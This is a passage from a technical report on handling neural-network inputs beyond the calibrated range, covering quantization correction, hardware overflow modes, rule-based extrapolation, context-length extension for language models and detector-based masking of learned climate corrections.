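$$\hat{x} = (1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda\left[(x - \mu_t)\,\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t + \epsilon} + \mu_s\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The expression in square brackets moves the channel all the way back to its calibrated mean and spread, and $\lambda$ sets how much of that correction to apply. For example, if a channel's mean has moved from 0 to 1 and its standard deviation has fallen from 2 to 1, the full correction turns a value of 3 into 4. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the setting for the inner layers, the result is 3.5. QuAR also limits the ratio of the two standard deviations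 to between 1/3 and 3, so that a channel that has almost stopped varying can't produce enormous values.

The running statistics start at their calibrated values and average over all the batches so far. QuAR makes a partial correction in the last four of the network's twelve blocks and a full correction just before the final classification layer. It needs no labels or retraining.

The main test used the highest severity level of ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. The table shows the percentage of images that each version classified correctly. The middle column shows the best of five other methods that adapt to new data without backpropagation, the computationally intensive procedure used in training.

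| Precision of weights and activations | No adaptation | Best alternative | QuAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 28.4 | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| 4 bits | 47.3 | 50.9 | 53.6 |
| 6 bits | 47.7 | 51.4 | 54.4 |
| 8 bits | 54.4 | 58.2 | 60.4 |

The 4-bit and 6-bit networks start from similar accuracy partly because Cha and colleagues used a more advanced quantizer at 3 and 4 bits. Without quantization or adaptation, the network classified 55.6% of the images correctly.

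QuAR also improved the unquantized network by 3.8 points, compared with 6.1 to 7.6 points for the quantized ones. At least half of its benefit to the quantized networks therefore comes from correcting the distribution shift, and the rest seems to come from using the quantizer's levels properly. In the 6-bit network, QuAR reduced the share of channels that had lost half a bit from a fifth to 7%, and none of the alternatives reduced it by more than a percentage point.

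The correction can raise or lower accuracy, depending on which blocks it is applied to. In a test without the final-layer correction, adjusting the last four blocks of the 6-bit network raised accuracy from 47.7% to 53.4%. Adjusting the first four blocks instead lowered it to 32.1%, and adjusting all twelve lowered it to 31.9%. Cha and colleagues attribute the drops to errors in the early corrections, which pass through many more layers and grow on the way.

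QuAR adds about 10% to the processing time. SPA, a method that does use backpropagation, was more accurate at 6 bits (59.1%), but it took about five times as long as the unadapted network and needed almost 15 times the memory.

The main reason for caution is that QuAR treats a change in a channel's average as a nuisance to remove. That is reasonable for fog on a photograph, because fog doesn't change the correct label. All of these tests used image classifiers. In a network that predicts electricity demand from temperature, a heatwave would also shift the averages, and the correction would partly cancel the signal that the forecast depends on.

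### Rescaling instead of clipping

Clipping can do much more damage in a system that feeds its outputs back into itself. *Post-training Quantization for Hybrid Iterative Generative Models* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines image generators that build a picture piece by piece. A large network determines roughly what the next pieces should contain, and a small one produces each piece by removing noise from random numbers over 100 steps. Finished pieces influence later ones.

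At each step, the small network predicts the noise and the software subtracts a multiple of that prediction. The multiplier also scales any rounding error in the prediction, and it is largest in the early steps. The result of the subtraction becomes the input to the next step, where it can exceed the static range. Clipping it adds another error, and the errors accumulate until the picture is ruined.

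Gao and colleagues rescale such values instead. In the unquantized model, the inputs to the small network follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. They calculated that all of the roughly 34,000 values in one pass should stay within ±5.545 with a probability of 99.9%, and used this as the limit $G$. When any channel exceeds the limit, the software

1. finds the largest magnitude $m$ among the channels that exceed it,
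2. divides all the values in those channels by $m/G$,
3. quantizes them, and
4. multiplies them back by $m/G$.

If the largest magnitude in a channel is 11.09, the software divides the channel's values by 2, so 11.09 just fits and a value of 4 becomes 2. Step 4 restores them to approximately 11.09 and 4, but the quantization step in those channels is twice as coarse. In effect, the software uses a dynamic range only when the static range is too small.

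In a test with a smaller set of images, limits from 3 to 6 gave almost the same quality, but a limit of 7 was clearly worse.

The table shows 8-bit results for the smallest of three generators, measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. The "boundary layers" are the first and last layers of the small network, where the amplified errors appear. "Separate ranges" means a second range for the few channels whose values are always unusually large.

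| What was quantized, and how | FID |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.30 |
| All layers, standard method | 252.41 |
| All layers, with rescaling | 11.34 |
| All layers, with rescaling and separate ranges | 3.61 |
| All except the boundary layers, standard method | 10.34 |
| All except the boundary layers, with separate ranges | 3.50 |

An FID above 250 means the images are useless, so rescaling made the model usable again, but leaving the two boundary layers unquantized worked slightly better. The difference was greater on the largest generator, which had an FID of 6.89 and ran 1.79 times as fast as the original with rescaling, compared with an FID of 3.77 and 1.99 times the original speed with unquantized boundary layers. Checking and rescaling the values took more time than quantizing those layers saved. Rescaling is therefore most useful on hardware that can't run a few layers at higher precision.

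Gao and colleagues also set a separate static range for each generation step, based on 32 sample runs. On the medium-sized generator, this gave an FID of 6.06, compared with 8.29 for a single range based on the overall maximum. When activations change predictably from step to step, a schedule of static ranges can provide some of the benefit of dynamic ranges without run-time measurement.

### What the hardware does at the limit

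So far, every value beyond the limit has been clipped to it. Some hardware and software handles such values differently by default, and the result can be much worse than clipping.

In the 8-bit format from the start of this report, with an offset of zero and a scale of 0.05, an activation of 6.5 corresponds to the integer 130, but the largest signed 8-bit integer is 127. *Saturation* stores 127, which represents 6.35, an error of 0.15. *Wrap-around* keeps only the lowest 8 bits, so 130 becomes 130 − 256 = −126. This represents −6.3, so the layer's strongest activation becomes one of its most negative, with an error of 12.8.

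In ONNX, *QuantizeLinear* saturates integer results, keeping signed 8-bit values between −128 and 127 and signed 4-bit values between −8 and 7. *Cast* instead wraps out-of-range values when it converts one integer type to another, so 200 becomes −56 in signed 8 bits. When *Cast* converts a floating-point number to an integer type that can't hold it, the result is undefined, so two programs may return different numbers for the same model. A developer who replaces the quantization step with a division and a cast could therefore lose the saturation without changing any result within the range.

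Reconfigurable chips, or FPGAs, offer a choice. AMD's *Overflow Modes* (2023) lists the options for its design tools. In a signed 4-bit integer, which holds −8 to 7, they give the following results:

| Mode | 19 becomes | −19 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 7 | −8 |
| Symmetric saturation | 7 | −7 |
| Saturation to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Wrap-around | 3 | −3 |

Saturation to zero is a kind of masking applied to a single number. It may suit a value that is probably an error, but it also zeroes a genuine activation that rises slightly past 7.

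The default is wrap-around, because it needs no extra circuitry. According to AMD's *Overview of Arbitrary Precision Fixed Point Data Types*, saturation can use up to 20% more lookup tables, the basic building blocks of FPGAs. hls4ml, a tool that turns trained networks into FPGA designs, also wraps by default, though its documentation warns that this can cause severe errors. Its type `fixed<16,6>` has 16 bits, 6 of them for the sign and whole part, so it holds values from −32 to just under 32, and an activation of 33 becomes −31. The type `fixed<16,6,RND,SAT>` rounds and saturates instead.

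Defaults can also change when a design moves between tools. MathWorks notes that MATLAB saturates by default, while the language for hardware synthesis wraps around. An engineer who tests a network in MATLAB and then rewrites it by hand for a chip could get wrap-around without choosing it.

Wrap-around has one legitimate use, in running totals. When signed 8-bit arithmetic with wrap-around computes 100 + 50 − 60, 150 becomes −106, and subtracting 60 gives −166, which wraps to the correct answer of 90. With saturation, 150 becomes 127 and the result is 67. Wrapping gives the right total whenever the final total fits in the 8-bit range, but can be badly wrong when it doesn't. Using more bits for the running total avoids both problems, and the RecGPT-Mobile Team's design does this.

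Floating-point formats with 8 bits can also convert a value that is too large to infinity or "not a number" instead of clamping it. ONNX's *Float stored in 8 bits* describes four of these formats. E4M3FN, used mostly for weights, goes up to 448. E5M2, used mostly for training gradients, goes up to 57,344 but has coarser steps. By default, ONNX clamps anything larger to the format's largest value. With the "saturate" setting off, a value that is too large becomes infinity in E5M2 and "not a number" in E4M3FN, which has no code for infinity.

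"Not a number" usually spreads to everything computed from it, so one large activation can make the whole output unusable. That may be better than a plausible wrong answer if the program checks for it and has a fallback. Without such a check, saturation is the safer setting.

Manufacturers handle overflow differently. NVIDIA's *__nv_fp8_e5m2* documents a conversion that saturates. Huawei's *aclrtFloatOverflowMode*, a more general setting for its AI chips, produces infinity or "not a number" by default. Huawei keeps its saturation mode only for compatibility with older versions, and one of its newer cards doesn't support it.

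In version 23 of ONNX's *Cast*, converting infinity to the E4M3FNUZ format with saturation on gave "not a number", but from version 24 it gives the largest finite value. A network that divides by zero could therefore fail visibly under version 23 but return an ordinary-looking number under version 24.

The quickest way to find out whether a deployed network saturates or wraps around is to test the compiled version on the actual hardware with values just below, just above and far above each limit. If it saturates, the stored value stops changing at the limit, whereas if it wraps around, the value changes sign as soon as it crosses the limit. Tests that use only values within the limits will not show this sign change.

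## Extrapolating by a prescribed rule

Data from inside the range can't determine what a function does outside it, so extrapolation needs a reason beyond the data. For example, a contract may fix what a financial product is worth at extreme prices. Sometimes the only reason is a general preference for simple curves, which is much weaker but can still work better than the network's default.

### Linear continuation in environmental records

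In environmental science, neural networks often predict only slightly better than linear regression, and sometimes worse. Hsieh suspected that extrapolation was part of the reason. Rainfall, unlike a pixel's brightness, has no fixed maximum, so new weather data can be far outside the training range.

The study used six records: the flows of the Englishman and Stave rivers, rainfall at Vancouver's airport, sediment in the Fraser River, wind speed at Jersey's airport and fine-particle pollution in Beijing. Hsieh trained on the earlier part of each record and tested on the later part, then swapped the two. One of the twelve tests had only three outliers (inputs beyond the 99th percentile of Mahalanobis distance), so Hsieh left it out.

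Each nonlinear prediction was the average of 100 small networks. Their hidden weights were random, and training fitted only the output weights, by least squares. This was fast enough for Hsieh to repeat the procedure 200 times for each of three activation functions. The 200 trials used the same data, so their spread shows the effect of the random weights, not of differences in the weather.

On ordinary inputs, the networks had lower errors than linear regression in every case except with one activation function on the Englishman River. On outliers, most of that advantage disappeared. Averaged over the datasets, the networks' typical error was higher than linear regression's, although the median difference was close to zero. A few trials were far worse than the rest, mainly on the Beijing and Stave records.

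Those two records also had the most extreme inputs. Hsieh measures this by rescaling each input so that its training range runs from −1 to 1, then taking the largest magnitude in the test data:

$$r = \max \left| \frac{2(x - a)}{b - a} - 1 \right|$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the input's smallest and largest training values. For the temperature network, whose range is −10 to 40 °C, a reading of 46 °C gives 1.24. Hsieh calls values above 1.5 strong and values above 3 extreme. Four of the eleven tests exceeded 3. Jersey's record scored about 1.25 in both directions, and the networks did well on outliers there too. The measure doesn't account for how much the model relies on each input, so a high value for an unimportant input may do little harm.

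During a storm in Beijing in July 2012, accumulated rainfall reached 223 mm, while the training maximum was 51.1 mm, so $r$ was 7.73. Rain washes particles out of the air, and the measured pollution fell. Most trials predicted negative pollution, which Hsieh's procedure changed to zero, but some predicted very high pollution. Even within a single trial, most of the 100 networks gave large negative values, but many gave large positive ones. Changing negative predictions to zero made most trials look accurate only because the true level happened to be low.

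### Building the continuation

Hsieh's alternative continues the nonlinear model in a straight line. With several inputs there is no single direction in which to measure the slope, so the method makes four estimates for each outlier:

1. Start at the nearest training point and step further into the data, directly away from the outlier, by a quarter of the distance between the outlier and that point. Use the network's outputs at both ends of the step to calculate a slope, and continue it to the outlier.
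2. Do the same with a step of half the distance.
3. On the line from the outlier to the centre of the data, start level with the nearest training point. Measure the slope over half the distance to the centre and continue it.
4. Do the same over the full distance to the centre.

The prediction is the median of these four values and the network's own output. Suppose the network has one input, the data is centred on 4 with a maximum of 10, and the outlier is 14. The network's outputs at 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10 are 5, 14, 16.4, 18.5 and 20, and its output at 14 is 55. The four estimates are 26, 27.2, 28 and 30, so the median of all five values is 28. With these estimates, the median stays between 27.2 and 28 whatever the network outputs at 14.

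The long steps follow the curve at the edge less closely, but they make the slope less sensitive to errors in the fit, which are larger where training data is sparse.

This method generally had lower errors on outliers than the networks. More usefully, it prevented the worst failures. The error fell much more than usual in many trials and never rose much more than usual. In the three most extreme cases, it fell by 2 to 3.5 times the record's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the target normally varies.

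The advantage over linear regression was smaller. The typical error was lower, but unusually bad trials were more common than unusually good ones, and the correlation between predictions and observations was about the same. The advantage was clearer when Hsieh lowered the outlier threshold to the 95th percentile, which includes milder outliers. This fits the error bound for linear extrapolation, in which the curvature term grows with the square of the distance.

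The more complicated method did better on the Stave River. The snowpack there reached the equivalent of 231 mm of water in March 2011, against a training maximum of 64 mm. For about four weeks around that time, the networks severely overpredicted the river's flow. Linear regression underpredicted it, because deep snow usually means that water is frozen and the flow is low. In warm weather, however, deep snow means more meltwater. The linear continuation performed well, probably because it starts from a nonlinear fit that can account for this interaction.

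Hsieh recommends screening new inputs and, for strong or extreme outliers, either replacing the nonlinear prediction with linear regression or the linear continuation, or warning that no reliable prediction is possible. Only the warning avoids extrapolating. Hsieh also argues that researchers should exclude outliers when they compare neural networks with linear regression. Excluding them isolates the cause of a poor score, but a forecaster still has to handle outliers, which were common on the Stave River. Reporting results separately for outliers and other inputs, as Hsieh's study does, is more informative.

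### Tails fixed by a contract

The case for extrapolation is much stronger when theory gives the shape of the tail, as it does for a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price called the strike. If the strike is 10 and the share trades at 2, the option is almost worthless. If the share trades at 30, the holder will almost certainly buy, and with zero interest rates the option is worth about 20. Plotted against the share price, the option's value is therefore flat on the left and has a slope of 1 on the right.

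Routray and Hientzsch (2025), in *Enforcing Asymptotic Behavior with DNNs for Approximation and Regression in Finance*, build these tails into the model:

$$f(x) = A(x) + N(x)\,Z(x)$$

$A$ follows the known tails below a lower limit $l$ and above an upper limit $u$, with a smooth cubic curve joining them. $N$ is an ordinary neural network. $Z$ is zero outside the limits, and between them it is

$$Z(x) = \frac{(x-l)^2\,(x-u)^2}{l\,u}$$

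Because of the squares, both $Z$ and its slope reach zero at the limits, so the pieces join without a kink. Outside the limits, the network has no influence.

Their example is an option with a strike of 10, one year to expiry and a volatility of 10%, with limits at 7 and 13. With exact tails, $A$ is 0 below 7 and $x - 10$ above 13. The cubic between them simplifies to $(x-7)^2/12$, which has a slope of 0 at 7 and 1 at 13. At a share price of 10, $A$ is 0.75, but the Black-Scholes price is 0.40. $Z$ is 0.89 there, so the network must learn to output about −0.39. At a share price of 100, the model returns 90 regardless of the network's output.

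Routray and Hientzsch trained small networks on 50,000 share prices between 0 and 20. Adding the tails made training converge faster and reduced the error. In their tests, estimating the tails' slopes and heights from the data gave almost the same results as using the true values. Training the slopes and heights along with the network's weights worked less well.

These experiments test accuracy more than extrapolation, because the training data covered both tails. The contract is the reason to trust the model at a price of 100. An estimated slope of 0.999 would make almost no difference at a price of 20 but would add an error of 0.09 at 100, so an engineer who knows the exact slope should use it instead of estimating it.

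The limits also need to be far enough out that the true value there is close to the straight line. With 10% volatility, the true value at a share price of 13 is only 0.0015 above the line. If volatility were 30%, the gap would be 0.36, and limits of 7 and 13 would force the model to be wrong at the edge, however much data it was trained on.

The approach simplifies an earlier one by Alexandre Antonov, Michael Konikov and Vladimir Piterbarg, described in *Setting boundaries for neural networks*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. They subtract a spline with the correct tails from the pricing function and train a specially built network on the remainder, forcing the network's output to zero outside a chosen region. Konikov's reason was that ordinary networks can produce "completely unpredictable and uncontrolled results" outside their training region.

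### Linear tails in Sprecher Networks

In a Sprecher Network, no such theory supports the straight line that extends the outer spline past its end. The last piece of the fitted curve sets the line's slope. The network rarely needs the line, because Hägg and colleagues calculate the outer spline's input range and adjust the spline to cover that range.

Batch normalization makes the calculation less certain. When it uses statistics from the current batch, the software assumes that the normalized values lie between −4 and 4. If the values follow a bell curve, about one in 16,000 will fall outside those limits, and the next inner spline will clamp those values if its range ends at the same limits.

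When the range of a spline moves, its stored coefficients no longer describe the same curve. Resampling the coefficients after each move reduced the average test error from 0.046 to 0.029, though results still varied considerably between random seeds. Hägg and colleagues kept the ranges fixed in one application, solving a physics equation, so the linear tails have to handle more of the inputs.

### Positions beyond the trained context length

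Language models extrapolate whenever a text is longer than the texts used in training. In a transformer, the standard architecture, an operation called attention scores every earlier token for its relevance to the current one, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Word order matters, so the model also uses each token's position or its distance from the current token. If the training texts were 2,048 tokens long, token 3,000 has an out-of-range position even if every word is common.

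Some early models stored a learned vector for each position, so they had nothing to use past the last one. The original transformer instead calculated each vector with sines and cosines, which work for any position. However, *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) found that when such a model was trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, its predictions got worse on texts more than about 50 tokens longer than that.

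*Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* (2018) clamps the distance between tokens to a maximum $k$, on the hypothesis that exact distances stop mattering beyond some point. In an example with $k = 3$ from *Multiplicative Position-aware Transformer Models for Language Understanding* (2021), the model learns seven vectors, one for each distance from −3 to 3, and a token 4,000 places back gets the same vector as one 3 places back. Clamping is safer here than with a sensor reading because most pairs of tokens in a training text are more than 3 apart, so the model has learned to use the last vector for everything far away. However, this vector doesn't show which of two distant tokens came first.

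Google's T5 model uses a similar rule. It adds a learned number to each score, and all distances beyond a certain point share the same number. Press and colleagues found that a model of this kind, trained on 1,024 tokens, kept improving for up to 800 extra tokens, but training took at least twice as long in their setup. Clamped distances are still used. *Fast and Exact Relative-Position Attention via Structure-Aware Kernels* (2026), which speeds up attention of this type, includes a saturation limit in its definition of distance.

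Press and colleagues proposed ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the tokens. Each of the parallel attention units, called heads, has its own fixed slope. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. For a token 100 places back, the head with the steepest slope subtracts 50, which makes the token's weight negligible. The head with the shallowest slope subtracts 0.39, which multiplies the weight by about 0.68 before the softmax normalizes the weights. At 2,000 places back, even that head multiplies the weight by only 0.0004. The penalty is predictable at any distance, but it makes distant text progressively harder to use.

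A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with ALiBi on 1,024 tokens predicted 2,048-token texts slightly better than a standard model trained on 2,048 tokens, and used 11% less memory. Performance was best at about twice the training length and remained good up to 10,000 tokens.

Much of the gain came from the way the test divided long documents into blocks. The first words of each block are hard to predict because they have almost no context, and longer blocks mean fewer such words in a document. Good average predictions therefore don't prove that the model was using distant text.

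### Compressing positions into the trained range

According to *Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), most open-weight models now use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which has largely replaced ALiBi and T5's method. An attention score compares a vector for the current token with a vector for an earlier one. RoPE splits both vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens.

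The pairs rotate at different speeds. In Meta's original LLaMA models, the fastest pair completes a turn in about 6 tokens and the slowest in about 54,000. Over a 2,048-token training text, the fastest goes through every angle hundreds of times, but the slowest turns by only 14 degrees. At token 8,192 the slowest reaches 54 degrees, an angle it never reached in training.

Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, measured the effect using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. LLaMA's smallest model had a perplexity of 7.2 at 2,048 tokens and more than 1,000 at 4,096. The model failed to answer a question at token 3,000 even if the answer was at token 2,900, well within the trained distance, so it wasn't simply ignoring distant text. They attribute this to attention scores that are small at trained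 distances but can become enormous at longer ones.

Position interpolation, proposed by Chen and colleagues, rescales positions. To extend the context from $L$ to $L'$ tokens, it multiplies every position by $L/L'$. With a trained length of 2,048 and a new length of 8,192, token 8,000 gets position 2,000, and neighbouring tokens are a quarter of a position apart. The model hasn't seen these fractional positions, but they lie between positions it has learned, and a smooth curve can't move far between two known points that are close together. Chen and colleagues proved an upper bound on the interpolation error that is about 600 times smaller than the known bound for extrapolation. The actual errors may differ by a larger or smaller factor.

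After up to 1,000 steps of further training, the smallest model had a perplexity of 6.77 on 32,768-token texts. Its perplexity on 2,048-token texts rose slightly, from 7.20 to 7.23, because the compression also changes positions within the original 2,048-token range. Without compression, more than 10,000 steps of further training extended the usable context from 2,048 tokens to only 2,560.

Strong compression makes neighbouring tokens hard to tell apart. Models extended this way got worse beyond about 8 times the original length, as Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, note. Their method avoids compressing the fast pairs, which have already gone through every angle and which distinguish nearby tokens. For LLaMA models, YaRN

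- fully compresses pairs that complete less than one turn over the trained length,
- leaves pairs that complete more than 32 turns unchanged, and
- partly compresses the pairs in between.

YaRN also multiplies the attention scores by $(0.1 \ln s + 1)^2$, where $s$ is the extension factor. At 16 times the original length, this is about 1.63. The scaling concentrates the softmax weights on fewer tokens, which offsets their tendency to spread out in longer texts. Peng and colleagues reported that YaRN needed a tenth of the training tokens and 40% of the training steps of earlier methods.

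### Current practice

Developers now often extend the context windows of open-weight models without further training, which makes the choice of $s$ more important. A fixed $s$ has the same drawback as a static quantization range. If it is large enough for the longest text, it unnecessarily compresses the positions in shorter ones. Dynamic methods recalculate $s$ from the current text length.

Jet-Long, which Tang and colleagues at NVIDIA published in July 2026, is a dynamic method that also treats nearby and distant tokens differently. Distances up to 2,048 tokens keep their exact values. For anything farther away, the software divides positions by a whole number $G$ and rounds down:

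$$G = \max\left(1, \left\lceil \frac{\text{current length}}{\text{trained length}} \right\rceil\right)$$

With a trained length of 32,768 and a text of 100,000 tokens, $G$ is 4, and tokens 40,000 to 40,003 all get position 10,000. Texts within the trained length have $G = 1$, so the model behaves exactly as before. The method needs exact distances between nearby tokens. Without them, the accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters fell from about 77% to 4% at about 64,000 tokens.

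Dynamic NTK also recalculates its compression from the current length, and compresses slow pairs more than fast ones. The next table shows accuracy on RULER, a set of 13 tasks such as finding facts in long texts, for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and a trained length of 256K tokens.

| Method | 256K tokens | 512K tokens | 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extension | 74.7 | 67.2 | 26.8 |
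| YaRN, fixed factor | 62.2 | 59.8 | 57.7 |
| Dynamic NTK | 74.9 | 69.8 | 53.0 |
| Jet-Long | 74.7 | 72.0 | 64.0 |

YaRN's fixed factor lowered the score by 12.5 points at the trained length, where no extension was necessary. The dynamic methods avoided that loss, and Jet-Long scored highest at both longer lengths. On a smaller chat-tuned Qwen3 model, however, Dynamic NTK outscored it at 64K tokens, 77.6 to 74.9. Jet-Long also processes long prompts 12% to 17% more slowly than a standard fast implementation of attention.

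Even the best method loses accuracy when the extension is large. On a Llama 3 model with a trained length of 8K, Jet-Long scored 57.6 at 64K tokens and 43.9 at 128K. The unextended model scored zero at both lengths.

Another approach reuses trained angles in a cycle. *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) applies it to layers in which each token attends only to a window of recent tokens. After the last position in the window, the angles start again. This can cause a jump. For example, with a window of 1,000 tokens, a pair that turns once every 300 tokens is a third of the way through a turn when it restarts. The "harmonic" version uses only periods that divide the window evenly, such as 250. Both versions remained stable beyond the training length, while RoPE and its compressed variants did not.

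### Removing position encodings after training

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* that compression unavoidably changes which distant tokens some attention heads select. Keeping the slowest pairs within their trained angles requires compressing them by at least the full extension factor, and heads that match content rely mainly on those pairs. In the paper's tests without further training, YaRN kept perplexity steady but was little better than cutting off the older text, because the model couldn't retrieve facts from far back.

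Tang and colleagues' results suggest this is too pessimistic for larger models. If the relevant facts are spread evenly through a text of 1M tokens, a model that can use only the last 256K should find about a quarter of them, but YaRN scored 57.7.

Gelberg and colleagues' method, DroPE, trains a model with RoPE, removes the position encoding, then briefly continues training at the original context length. The model can still infer word order because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Training without position encodings from the start also works, but such models learn more slowly and end up with worse predictions.

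In one experiment, models with half a billion parameters trained on 16 billion tokens. The DroPE model had RoPE for the first 14 billion and no position encoding for the last 2 billion, and it matched the RoPE model's perplexity at the original length. At twice that length, the models had to find facts hidden in long texts. The table shows the percentage of successful trials:

| Method | Facts for several keys | One key among many | All facts for one key |
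|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with position interpolation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| No position encoding from the start | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

ALiBi's low scores confirm that a model can maintain stable perplexity without being able to use distant text. Position interpolation's zeros are partly due to the test using it without further training, which Chen and colleagues intended it to have. DroPE scored highest on every task but still failed most trials.

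DroPE raised the average score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three long-document tasks from 20.0 to 26.1, compared with 21.9 for the best compression method tested. This took another 20 billion tokens of training, whereas Jet-Long needs none. DroPE is therefore more practical for a model's developer than for someone deploying it.

Language models without position encodings still have a calibration range. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) found that these models form their own internal representations of position. Past the trained length, these representations go out of range and attention breaks down. The paper's remedy is to stretch the representations learned within the trained length over the longer text, which is another form of position interpolation.

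## Switching off a learned component and falling back on a baseline

When no rule for extending a learned function beyond its calibration range is justified, software can switch the function off and use a simpler model instead. Most of the evidence for this kind of masking comes from weather and climate models, where a physics model already exists and a network only improves it or speeds it up.

### The design and its origin

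Sanford and Clark write the design as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x) + \eta(x)\,g(x)$$

Here $x$ is the state of one column of air, $f$ is the physics model and $g$ is the learned correction. The detector sets $\eta$ to 1 if $x$ is inside the calibration range and to 0 otherwise. If the physics model cools a column by 0.5 °C per hour and the correction warms it by 0.2 °C per hour, the column cools by 0.3 °C per hour when $\eta = 1$ and by 0.5 °C per hour when $\eta = 0$.

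Switching off the learned component only makes sense if $f$ gives usable results alone. Sanford and Clark's $f$ is a complete climate model, whereas the base function of a KAN usually isn't usable without its spline.

The idea goes back to *compound parameterization*. A parameterization is a simplified calculation of a process that a climate model can't resolve on its grid, such as cloud formation or the absorption of sunlight. In *Neural network approach for robust and fast calculation of physical processes* (2008), Krasnopolsky, Fox-Rabinovitz and colleagues replaced a model's sunlight calculation with a network that ran about 20 times as fast. They then trained a second network to predict the first one's error from the same inputs. If the predicted error exceeds the mean error plus two standard deviations, the software runs the original calculation instead.

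On test data, the predicted and actual errors had a correlation of 0.87. The fallback reduced the typical error in the heating rate only slightly, from 0.19 to 0.17 °C per day, but it cut the worst underestimate from 46.1 to 9.2 °C per day. Krasnopolsky and colleagues also considered simple statistical checks on the network's output, but rejected them because they raised too many false alarms.

False alarms matter here because each one triggers the slow calculation. Krasnopolsky, Fox-Rabinovitz and Belochitski report in *Compound Parameterization for a Quality Control of Outliers and Larger Errors* that the fallback usually ran at only 0.05% to 0.1% of grid points during a 40-year simulation, so it barely affected the speed. If it had run at half of the grid points, the system would have been less than twice as fast as the original.

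The network approximates the original sunlight calculation, so falling back on that calculation is slower but no less accurate. In Sanford and Clark's design, the correction is meant to fix the fallback's errors, so masking a good correction makes the simulation less accurate.

### How feedback makes errors grow

A climate model feeds its output back in as the next input, so even a small bad correction can crash it if the correction outweighs the damping in the physics. Suppose a column is 1 °C too warm, and in each 15-minute step the physics removes 10% of the excess while a bad correction adds 15%. The excess then grows by 5% per step, which doubles it in about three and a half hours and multiplies it by more than 100 in a day. With the correction off, the excess halves in less than two hours.

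Models differ in how much they damp a network's errors. Krasnopolsky and colleagues found that their climate model usually damped the network's occasional large errors, whereas an ocean wave model with a similar network could become unstable within hours.

Sanford and Clark's corrections come from a simulation with a 3 km grid, which takes too much computing to run for many years. They ran a model with a 200 km grid alongside it and recorded the corrections needed to keep the coarse model close to the fine one. If a coarse column was 0.6 °C too cold, for example, they warmed it by 0.2 °C per hour, because they spread each correction over three hours. They trained a network to predict these corrections from the state of the column. In a free-running simulation with 13,824 columns and 15-minute steps, the software applies the network about 480 million times a year.

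The simulation was stable for a year when the network corrected only temperature and humidity, but it crashed after 38 days when the network also corrected winds. The upper air in the tropics had become too warm well before the crash. The tropics are already among the hottest regions, so the extra warmth probably took the air columns there beyond anything in the training data. Temperatures there rose sharply just before the crash. *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model*, which uses the same coarse model, reports that adding wind corrections produced fast-growing temperature errors within seven days.

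That paper also describes a limit on the network's outputs, set at three times the most extreme values in the training data. For temperature, the limit is 0.002 °C per second. This stops absurd single predictions, but it allows 7.2 °C of heating per hour, so it can't prevent a steady drift.

### A year with and without masking

Sanford and Clark ran seven simulations and compared the average climate in each with the fine model's. The table gives the root-mean-square errors for air temperature about 1.5 km above sea level, precipitation, and total water vapour in a column of air. "SVM" is the one-class support vector machine, and "box" is the min-max detector.

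| Correction and detector | Columns switched off | Temperature (°C) | Precipitation (mm/day) | Water vapour (kg/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics alone | 100% | 2.09 | 1.78 | 2.79 |
| Without winds, no detector | 0% | 1.86 | 1.43 | 3.31 |
| Without winds, SVM on temperature | 2.5% | 1.97 | 1.49 | 3.65 |
| With winds, no detector (first 38 days only) | 0% | 2.43 | 3.39 | 5.33 |
| With winds, box on temperature | 35.7% | 5.15 | 3.57 | 10.14 |
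| With winds, SVM on temperature | 40.0% | 1.58 | 1.40 | 2.66 |
| With winds, SVM on temperature and humidity | 50.7% | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.37 |

The last run had the lowest error on every measure even though it used the correction in only about half of the columns. In the stable version without winds, masking raised all three errors slightly. This fits the idea that masking reduces accuracy when the correction is harmless.

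The box prevented the crash, but the resulting climate was much worse than with physics alone. The box and the SVM on temperature switched off the correction in similar shares of columns, so the difference in their results must come from which columns they rejected and when. The box rejected the tropical columns only after they had warmed considerably. Switching off the correction then stopped the runaway warming, but the columns stayed too warm and remained outside the box. The SVM rejected them early enough to prevent the shift, so the correction could stay on near the equator much of the time. A smoother SVM, with a smaller $\gamma$, acted late, like the box.

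### Why so much masking helped

The detector rejected half of its inputs, probably because the wind correction was itself pushing many columns out of range, not because the detector was badly calibrated. Sanford and Clark's cut-off was lenient, and every rejected column scored lower than anything in the training data. The SVM on temperature also rejected only 2.5% of columns in the run without winds. The detector limited the damage from the wind correction while preserving its benefit elsewhere.

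The learned corrections are also often largest just before the detector rejects a column, so masking removes some of the largest corrections from the columns where the network has the least evidence for them.

Sanford and Clark also tested stricter and more lenient cut-offs. Errors were lowest when the detector rejected 40% to 60% of columns, and increased towards either extreme. The share of rejected columns rose quickly at the start of each run with winds and then stayed fairly steady, so the simulation didn't gradually turn into the physics model alone.

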